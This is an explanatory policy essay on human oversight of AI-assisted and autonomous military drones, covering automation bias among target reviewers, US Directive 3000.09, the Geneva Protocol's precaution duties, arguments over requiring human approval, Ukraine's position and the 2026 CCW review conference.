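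A commander can sometimes tell from the approval log that an officer is not checking alerts. On the country road, about 100 of the 135 alerts were wrong, so an officer who approved 130 of them was not checking. Near the assembly area, a perfect reviewer would approve 95 per cent, and someone who approved everything would leave almost the same log. A commander could distinguish the two by adding alerts already known to be false, with no weapon connected. If a reviewer approves 15 out of 20 of these, that reviewer's other approvals are little evidence that the alerts were correct.

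### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Experience reduces automation bias but does not remove it. The very experienced radiologists lost 37 percentage points of accuracy to wrong suggestions, compared with 60 points for the inexperienced. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 doctors in training, found that those at a higher level had about one-eleventh the odds of automation bias, but the sample is small and the result needs confirmation. Experience may not help with missed alerts. Jovchevski and colleagues report that in one flight simulator study, experienced pilots were more susceptible to errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

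None of this shows what a particular course would achieve. An army could find out by training a randomly chosen half of a group and then testing everyone on the same footage. The test is worth running because, judging by Horowitz and Kahn's survey, a short introduction to AI might move people from the bottom of the index, where respondents were cautious, to the middle, where they changed their answers most readily.

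Having people decide before they see the software's advice looks promising, given the contrast between the experiments, but none of them compared both orders on the same task. Reviewers in Ukraine's VEZHA system already classify flagged objects themselves, which is close to this approach. A display could also hide the software's label until the reviewer has entered one, and alerts with conflicting labels could then go to a second person. This takes extra time and does not help reviewers find vehicles that the software missed, because no alert prompts anyone to look for them.

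Telling people how reliable the software is can help or mislead them. The West Point cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was described as "extensively" tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. The civilians made almost no distinction. Trusting a well-tested adviser more would be sensible in real life, but in the experiment both advisers were wrong equally often, so the description only misled the cadets. A general statement such as "90 per cent accurate" could also mislead an officer on the country road, where only 26 per cent of the alerts were right. Recent results from the same road, with the same type of drone, would be more useful.

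Explanations have a mixed record of helping operators catch errors. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues asked 57 people with some knowledge of AI to check 20 alerts about cyberattacks on drones. The software misjudged six of them. One group saw only the software's verdict, another also had a dashboard of charts explaining it, and a third could question a chatbot about it.

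| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Kept a right first answer when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

The explanations improved accuracy, but someone who agreed with every verdict would have scored 70 per cent, so most of the improvement could have come from people agreeing more often. People became much worse at catching the software's errors, especially with the chatbot, although they found it slightly more useful than the dashboard. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's fluent answers made the advice easier to accept without checking the data.

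Other studies disagree about explanations. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, examined 37 studies of AI assistance and found contradictory results, including on whether experts show automation bias. They attribute this to poorly described tasks and too little testing with the systems' intended users. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to software more as its advice becomes harder to verify. An explanation that helps an officer check a claim, such as an enlarged picture of the supposed gun mount, is therefore probably more useful than a fluent paragraph about why the network chose "military vehicle".

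In research by Skitka and colleagues that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, people made fewer errors of both commission and omission when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. Making them answer for a different part of the task did not help. Judging reviewers by how many alerts they clear per hour is therefore likely to encourage speed rather than accuracy. Jovchevski and colleagues also favour software that shows people questions before they approve, such as what else the object might be. They acknowledge that this takes time and may not work when people have to decide within seconds.

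The evidence for limiting workload is somewhat indirect. Baker and colleagues reported the effect of wrong cues only for the dark blocks, so their results do not show how much better people would do with an easier picture. For the pathologists, time pressure did not make harmful changes more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathology experts, found that the experts relied more on the AI both under time pressure and when they felt more confident in their decisions. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to when a break is due.

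A stronger argument for a limit is that nobody can give 135 alerts 30 seconds each in half an hour. A unit that sets a limit must also decide what happens to the alerts above it. More reviewers could take them, or software could refer only the cases where a person's judgement helps most. If neither is possible, the remaining alerts should stay on the map as "unreviewed" and not become approved targets because a timer ran out.

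## What human control means and what the rules require

An officer who approves 135 alerts in half an hour counts as "in the loop", because nothing happens until the officer clicks. But the main notions of human control differ on whether that officer controls the attacks.

### In, on and out of the loop

A drone can operate with a person in the loop, who approves each action; with a person on the loop, who can stop the machine; or with people out of the loop, when the machine acts and nobody can stop it. These terms describe who has to do something before an attack goes ahead, but not what the person can see, how long they have to decide, or whether a refusal would reach the drone in time.

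Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that this vagueness does harm. Like "greenwashing", the title refers to language that puts a product in the best possible light. They think the phrase "human in the loop" often hides who decides what. They write about AI decision systems in general, such as those in healthcare and finance.

Wilson and colleagues distinguish a control loop from an information loop. In a control loop, sensor data flows one way and instructions flow back, as when a pilot steers an FPV drone by its video. In an information loop, someone only receives information, like a colleague who is "kept in the loop" about a project and normally doesn't have to act. An officer on the loop may spend most of a shift receiving information. Wilson and colleagues would rather ask who is involved, what they can see, when they can intervene, and whether intervening has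 any effect.

Their criticism fits some drone operations better than others. They write that decision systems have no real loop, because the decision does not normally flow back to the source of the information. A piloted drone does have one, and jamming cuts it. Their description is closer to the work of an officer at a distant headquarters who approves targets from a list that software has compiled from many sources.

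### Meaningful human control

The British organisation Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. The word "meaningful" is supposed to rule out approvals that are only a formality, but it does not define which approvals those are.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018):

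- The system responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. If the commander wants to spare civilians, a child beside the truck has to make a difference to what the drone does.
- At least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for the results.

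They call the first condition "tracking", which has nothing to do with following a vehicle from frame to frame, and the second "tracing".

Neither condition explicitly requires approval or a working link. A drone that reliably broke off its attack whenever a person came near the truck would come close to meeting the first condition, even if jamming had cut its link. If a pilot is steering the drone but cannot make out the child, that condition is not met.

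The conditions are hard to test, however. Nobody can list every fact that a commander would care about, and a detector that only has classes for vehicles cannot respond to a child. The second condition can fail in an ordinary army even when nobody is careless. If the developers understand only the network and the unit understands only the front, no single person understands what the drone will do there.

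### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense sets its policy on autonomous weapons in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Under this definition, a weapon is still autonomous if an operator can override it. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the 2012 version used the term "human operator", but removing "human" has little effect because the new glossary defines an operator as a person.

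A semi-autonomous weapon is one that "is intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. A drone sent to attack "trucks on this road" is therefore autonomous. A drone sent to attack a convoy of three trucks that an officer sees on the screen is semi-autonomous, even if its software picks which of the three to hit. If a farmer's truck joins the convoy before the drone arrives, the drone might pick that truck and would still be classed as semi-autonomous.

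The Congressional Research Service notes that these definitions rest mainly on the operator's role, not the weapon's sophistication. One advantage is that a crude drone that attacks anything warm counts as autonomous. But the word "intended" leaves a gap. Some weapons can run fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only by doctrine, according to Tan (2026) in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The directive requires a senior review for weapons with both modes, but not for a weapon that the military intends to use only in semi-autonomous mode.

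Weapons in both categories must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to approve each attack. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons and that "human in the loop" never appears in the department's policy. The confusion continued into June 2026, when NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted an official who described the directive as keeping a human in the loop.

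"Appropriate" can mean less judgment for a system that shoots down missiles than for one that attacks trucks. That flexibility is sensible, but it also means the phrase doesn't establish whether nine seconds per target is enough.

The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and an area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. Some defensive weapons are exempt from this review, such as a supervised system that protects a staffed base against incoming drones. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

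### Was the directive revised in 2026?

On 5 June 2026, presidential memorandum NSPM-11 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 definitions are the latest that outsiders can check.

A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the secretary that a hasty revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an enemy might trick a poorly tested American weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, so that the ally closes its bases to American forces.

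Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policy, was calmer and told Breaking Defense that there was "a lot more continuity here than change". He was describing the memorandum, while Gallego feared what the new directive might contain.

Congress may define the standard itself. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate bill would require operator supervision, a way to stop the weapon, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of how the weapon selected its targets. But NOTUS found that the Senate's defence bill does not specify what human judgment would involve. Requiring a way to stop the weapon does not establish how closely anyone must examine a target before an attack.

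### Three drones

Suppose an army sends three drones to the country road. The first marks a truck as a possible target, and an officer must approve the attack. The second locks on to a truck that its pilot picked from a kilometre away, and then a jammer cuts the link. The third flies without a link, searches a marked area for military trucks and attacks what it finds.

| Notion | Drone that proposes targets | Drone locked on by a pilot | Drone that searches alone |
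|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Yes | Yes, at the moment of the lock | No |
| On the loop | Stricter than that, since the drone waits for approval | Only until the link fails | No |
| Meaningful human control | If the officer can examine the evidence and refuse | If nothing relevant changes after the lock, or the drone responds to the change | Only where there is almost nothing it could wrongly attack |
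| Directive 3000.09 | Semi-autonomous | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous, so it needs a senior review |

The drone that proposes targets passes every test if the officer can see the video and has a few minutes to decide. If the officer sees only a map symbol and has five seconds, the drone still counts as semi-autonomous with a human "in the loop", but it fails the test of meaningful control.

The locked drone causes more disagreement. Suppose the truck drives into a village after the link has failed. A person approved this target, and the drone still counts as semi-autonomous under the American definition. But the drone cannot respond to the houses, so it fails the first of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions. It may also breach the directive's rule on time and area. If the commander intended an attack only on the open road, the drone should end the attack, because it cannot get further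 instructions.

A drone that searches for targets on its own has no human in the loop, wherever it flies. Over a stretch of sea where only warships sail, a commander who understands the software could argue that the two conditions hold, because few facts could change the decision. That argument is weaker than it looks, because a lifeboat could also be there, and its presence could change the decision.

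The Ukrainian manufacturer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi describes an extreme case, drones in "Terminator" mode. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* repeats the claim that ten quadcopters flew to Russian positions near Bakhmut with no connection or video. Kokhanovskyi said "everything it sees will be killed". If that is accurate, the drones responded only to a person's location and could not have spared a surrendering soldier, even in an area with no civilians.

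A law that required a person in the loop would thus allow the five-second approval and forbid the drone at sea, while a law that required meaningful human control might do the opposite. Governments have other wordings to choose from. The Cove, a website for Australian soldiers, lists three used by Australia's partners, including the American one. Britain uses "context-appropriate human involvement".

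### What the law of war requires

The most relevant treaty is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Ukraine and Russia are parties to it. The United States is not, but it accepts many of the same duties as customary law.

Armies must distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones. An object such as a truck is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A farmer's truck can meet that test if it is carrying shells, but not if it is carrying hay. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat them as one. The treaty sets no numerical threshold for doubt, so a confidence score of 0.83, even if well calibrated, does not determine whether the attacker must treat the person as a civilian.

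Article 57 lists the precautions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one;
- choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians;
- refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage.

They must also cancel or suspend an attack if "it becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one" or that the expected harm is excessive. "Feasible" is usually taken to mean practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones.

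These duties belong to people, even when software helps them verify a target. The protocol does not require a person to approve each weapon's final approach, however, and how much a person must verify depends on what counts as one attack. If every strike on a truck is a separate attack, somebody has to verify each truck. If a two-hour search of 200 square kilometres is a single attack, the planner can claim to have verified the targets by choosing the area and the classes of target. The protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary" and gives no maximum size, so the duty to verify weakens as the reading of "attack" broadens.

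### Who can carry out these duties once the link is gone

| Duty | Drone that proposes targets | Locked drone, link lost | Drone that searches alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell civilians from combatants | The officer, before approving | The pilot, before the lock | The planner, for the area as a whole; the software checks only the class of object |
| Take precautions | The officer and the commander | The pilot and the commander, before the lock | The planner, before launch |
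| Call off the attack | The officer, up to the release of the weapon and perhaps after it | Nobody; the drone might abort if developers built that in | Nobody; the drone might abort if developers built that in |

People can carry out the first two duties in advance, though with knowledge that goes out of date. The duty to call off an attack, however, concerns events after the decision to attack.

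The treaty requires an attack to stop if the mistake "becomes apparent". One could argue that a drone can never breach this rule while its link is jammed, because nobody is watching and so no mistake can become apparent to anyone. The law on artillery seems to support this reading, since it allows shells that nobody can call back.

But Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians. Deliberately arranging an attack so that nobody can notice a mistake is hard to reconcile with that duty when the army could easily have kept someone watching. The comparison with artillery is poor for a drone that follows a moving truck and even worse for one that searches for an hour.

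Developers could program the drone to abort an attack under certain conditions, for example if the software detects a person near the target. This would prevent some mistakes after the link has failed. But a person near the target may become visible only in the last few seconds, so the drone would often abort too late or not at all.

### Who answers for an error

Suppose the locked drone loses the truck behind a barn and hits a minibus. Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and it may owe compensation if they broke the rules. Autonomy does not change this. The official NOTUS quoted said the operator and the chain of command are responsible for the use of force.

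Holding an individual criminally responsible is much harder. The International Criminal Court can convict someone of attacking civilians only if it finds that they did so intentionally. The pilot intended to hit the truck, and the developers did not intend to hit anyone in particular. A commander can be guilty of failing to prevent subordinates' crimes, but a drone's mistake is not a crime committed by a subordinate. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that with sufficiently autonomous weapons, it may not be fair to hold anyone responsible.

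The Kabul strike is a reason to doubt that autonomy is the main cause of this gap. People made every decision in that strike, and the Pentagon still punished nobody for the ten civilian deaths. Honest mistakes in war often go unpunished, whether or not an autonomous system is involved.

Mistakes are harder to explain when a machine selects the target. In Kabul, investigators could ask the observers why they had mistaken water containers for explosives. If a drone attacks a truck on its own, no person chose that truck, so investigators depend on what the software recorded before the explosion. Keeping records of target selection, as the Senate bill proposes, would help if the drone can transmit them or its memory survives.

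### The case for approving every attack

Supporters of a rule that a person must approve each attack rely mainly on three arguments.

The argument from context is that a person should look at the scene before each attack. Whether an attack is lawful depends on facts that the rule's author did not foresee and the software does not recognise, such as a stretcher being loaded into the targeted truck, and a person can recognise at least some of these facts.

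The second premise is less secure than it seems. The pilot may have only the same few pixels as the software, and the observers in Kabul misread even good video. But a person who doesn't know what is in the truck can still wait, ask another unit or decide that the picture isn't good enough. The argument therefore supports approval by someone with evidence and time, but gives little support to a click within five seconds. It will also weaken somewhat if onboard models learn to recognise stretchers and surrendering soldiers reliably.

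The argument from accountability is that someone should answer for every killing, and that it is fair to hold a person to account only if they knew what the weapon was about to attack and could have prevented it. When a machine selects the target, nobody meets those conditions, so a person has to approve the target.

Critics can reject the second premise by arguing that a commander who sends out a badly tested drone is to blame even without knowing whom it will kill, just as someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground is. This argument works for blame but less well for criminal conviction, which usually requires more than carelessness.

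Required approval can also assign responsibility to the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", in which the operator takes the blame for a system that someone else designed. An officer with nine seconds per target could easily be blamed in this way. Wilson and colleagues cite research by Ben Green, who argues that policies requiring human oversight let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm.

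The argument from dignity has two premises: it wrongs a person to kill them without anyone having considered whether they should die, and software cannot consider this because it only compares pixels with classes. On this view, letting a machine select whom to kill would be wrong even if it never made a mistake.

One reply to the dignity argument is that artillery and landmines also kill people whom nobody has considered, and that dying because a tired officer clicked "approve" is no more dignified. Supporters can answer that many landmines are banned for related reasons, and that a drone, unlike a shell, sorts people into targets and non-targets. The argument applies fully to a drone that hunts people on foot, but it does not apply to an interceptor that rams an uncrewed Shahed. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has recommended banning autonomous weapons that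 target people, as well as those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, and restricting the rest.

### The case against

| Reason | Premises |
|---|---|
| Jamming | Some lawful targets are behind jammers. Approval just before the attack needs a link. The rule would therefore protect those targets. |
| Speed | Some attacks arrive within seconds. A person needs longer than that to decide. The rule would therefore leave the defenders unprotected. |
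| Soldiers' lives | Pilots near the front are in danger themselves. Drones that need no pilot would let them stay farther away or do something else. |
| Fewer errors | What matters most is how many people die by mistake. In some conditions software makes fewer mistakes than people do. |

Jamming is a strong reason against requiring a link until impact, but a weaker one against requiring a person to approve the target. The pilot can approve the target before the jammer cuts the link, as with target lock, or fly a fibre-optic drone. Requiring approval prevents attacks on targets that nobody could identify before contact was lost, such as a truck that moves around far behind the front. Giving up those attacks is a real military disadvantage, but they are also the ones in which a mistake is most likely to go unnoticed.

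The premises about speed are true of an FPV drone 15 seconds from a trench, but not of a truck that will be on the road for another ten minutes. Speed therefore justifies an exception for defence against incoming weapons, much like the exemptions in Directive 3000.09, but not a general rule for attacks.

Pilots are also in danger, and a government owes its soldiers protection. But protecting them by accepting more mistaken attacks moves the risk to people on the road, who may not know a drone is above them. The law allows commanders to consider their own soldiers' safety when deciding which precautions are feasible, but it does not allow them to drop the precautions. Relays and longer cables could also move pilots farther back while still letting them decide.

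The argument about errors would be the most important if its second premise were well supported. Wilson and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' review of more than 100 studies, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses occurred in decision tasks, and adding a person lowered performance where the AI was better than people. Experiments on automation bias also show that people often miss a machine's mistakes.

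A person who can only reject targets proposed by software may block correct attacks but cannot add wrong ones. An approval step can still lead to more wrong attacks indirectly, if an army loosens the software's settings because somebody will check the proposals. Suppose a strict setting produces 60 proposals, 3 of them wrong, and a looser one produces 120, 40 of them wrong. If a hurried reviewer catches half the mistakes under the looser setting, 20 wrong attacks go ahead, compared with 3 under the strict setting with no review.

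An army could avoid this by keeping the strict setting and the reviewer. Showing that software alone works better would require counts of mistaken attacks under both arrangements, and no army has published such counts.

### Ukraine's position

Ukraine is defending itself against a larger invader that, according to Ukrainian officials, has already used drones that choose their own targets. If only Ukraine requires human approval for each attack, Russian jammers protect Russian trucks and Ukrainian pilots bear the risk. The Ukrainian army also has a strong reason to avoid mistakes, because most of the civilians near the front are Ukrainian.

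According to UNITED24 Media, a government-backed outlet, the Ukrainian defence ministry's current rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets in the final stages of interception. But the same article reports that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for autonomous weapons. The ministry may have internal rules but no published policy. If so, outsiders cannot check how the rules treat a drone that has lost its link.

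Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, told the outlet that human-in-the-loop is "a nonsensical argument", because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine. He also said that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". He may well be right about what such a country will do, but the threat doesn't justify using any means, since the same reasoning would excuse Ukraine for attacking hospitals, which Ukraine does not claim a right to do.

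The law of war applies to the defender and the aggressor alike, so Ukraine must verify targets despite the danger it faces. But Additional Protocol I does not expressly require a human to approve each attack. Ukraine could drop that requirement for some weapons without breaking the treaty, provided planners can verify what the drones will attack. They could plausibly do this for interceptors, and for drones that attack armoured vehicles in an evacuated strip along the front. It is much less plausible for drones that attack trucks on a road farmers still use.

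### The November 2026 review conference

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties held a review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026. They decide by consensus, so any one state can block a proposal.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, according to the legal news service Jurist. The Stop Killer Robots campaign's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts all 98 as supporters, but Jurist describes them as "supporting or open to" negotiating such an instrument. The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions. Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons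 and raised procedural objections.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the wording in detail through the last days, though Løvold favours a treaty.

| When | What the text proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
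| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed. A group of government experts will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after that whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

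The wording that Løvold quotes from the decision sets no standard of human control, although the experts had been working on one. In their May 2025 draft, they asked for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines "judgment", the word the United States prefers, with "control", the word treaty supporters want. In a 2023 report, they had also agreed that states should, where necessary, limit a weapon's types of target and the duration, area and scale of its use. A drone that searches alone could comply with such limits if its area were small and its mission short. Løvold describes the report that the group adopted in September 2026 as heavily watered down, so it is unclear how much of this will remain.

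The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided over the conference, and the Swiss foreign ministry called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". The experts now have a task and a date, but the final text also has to pass by consensus, so the states that removed "negotiate" in November 2026 can keep binding rules out of it in 2028.

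Løvold concludes that states that want such rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Governments did this with the treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia joined neither, and in 2025 Ukraine announced it was leaving the mine ban because Russia was using mines against it.
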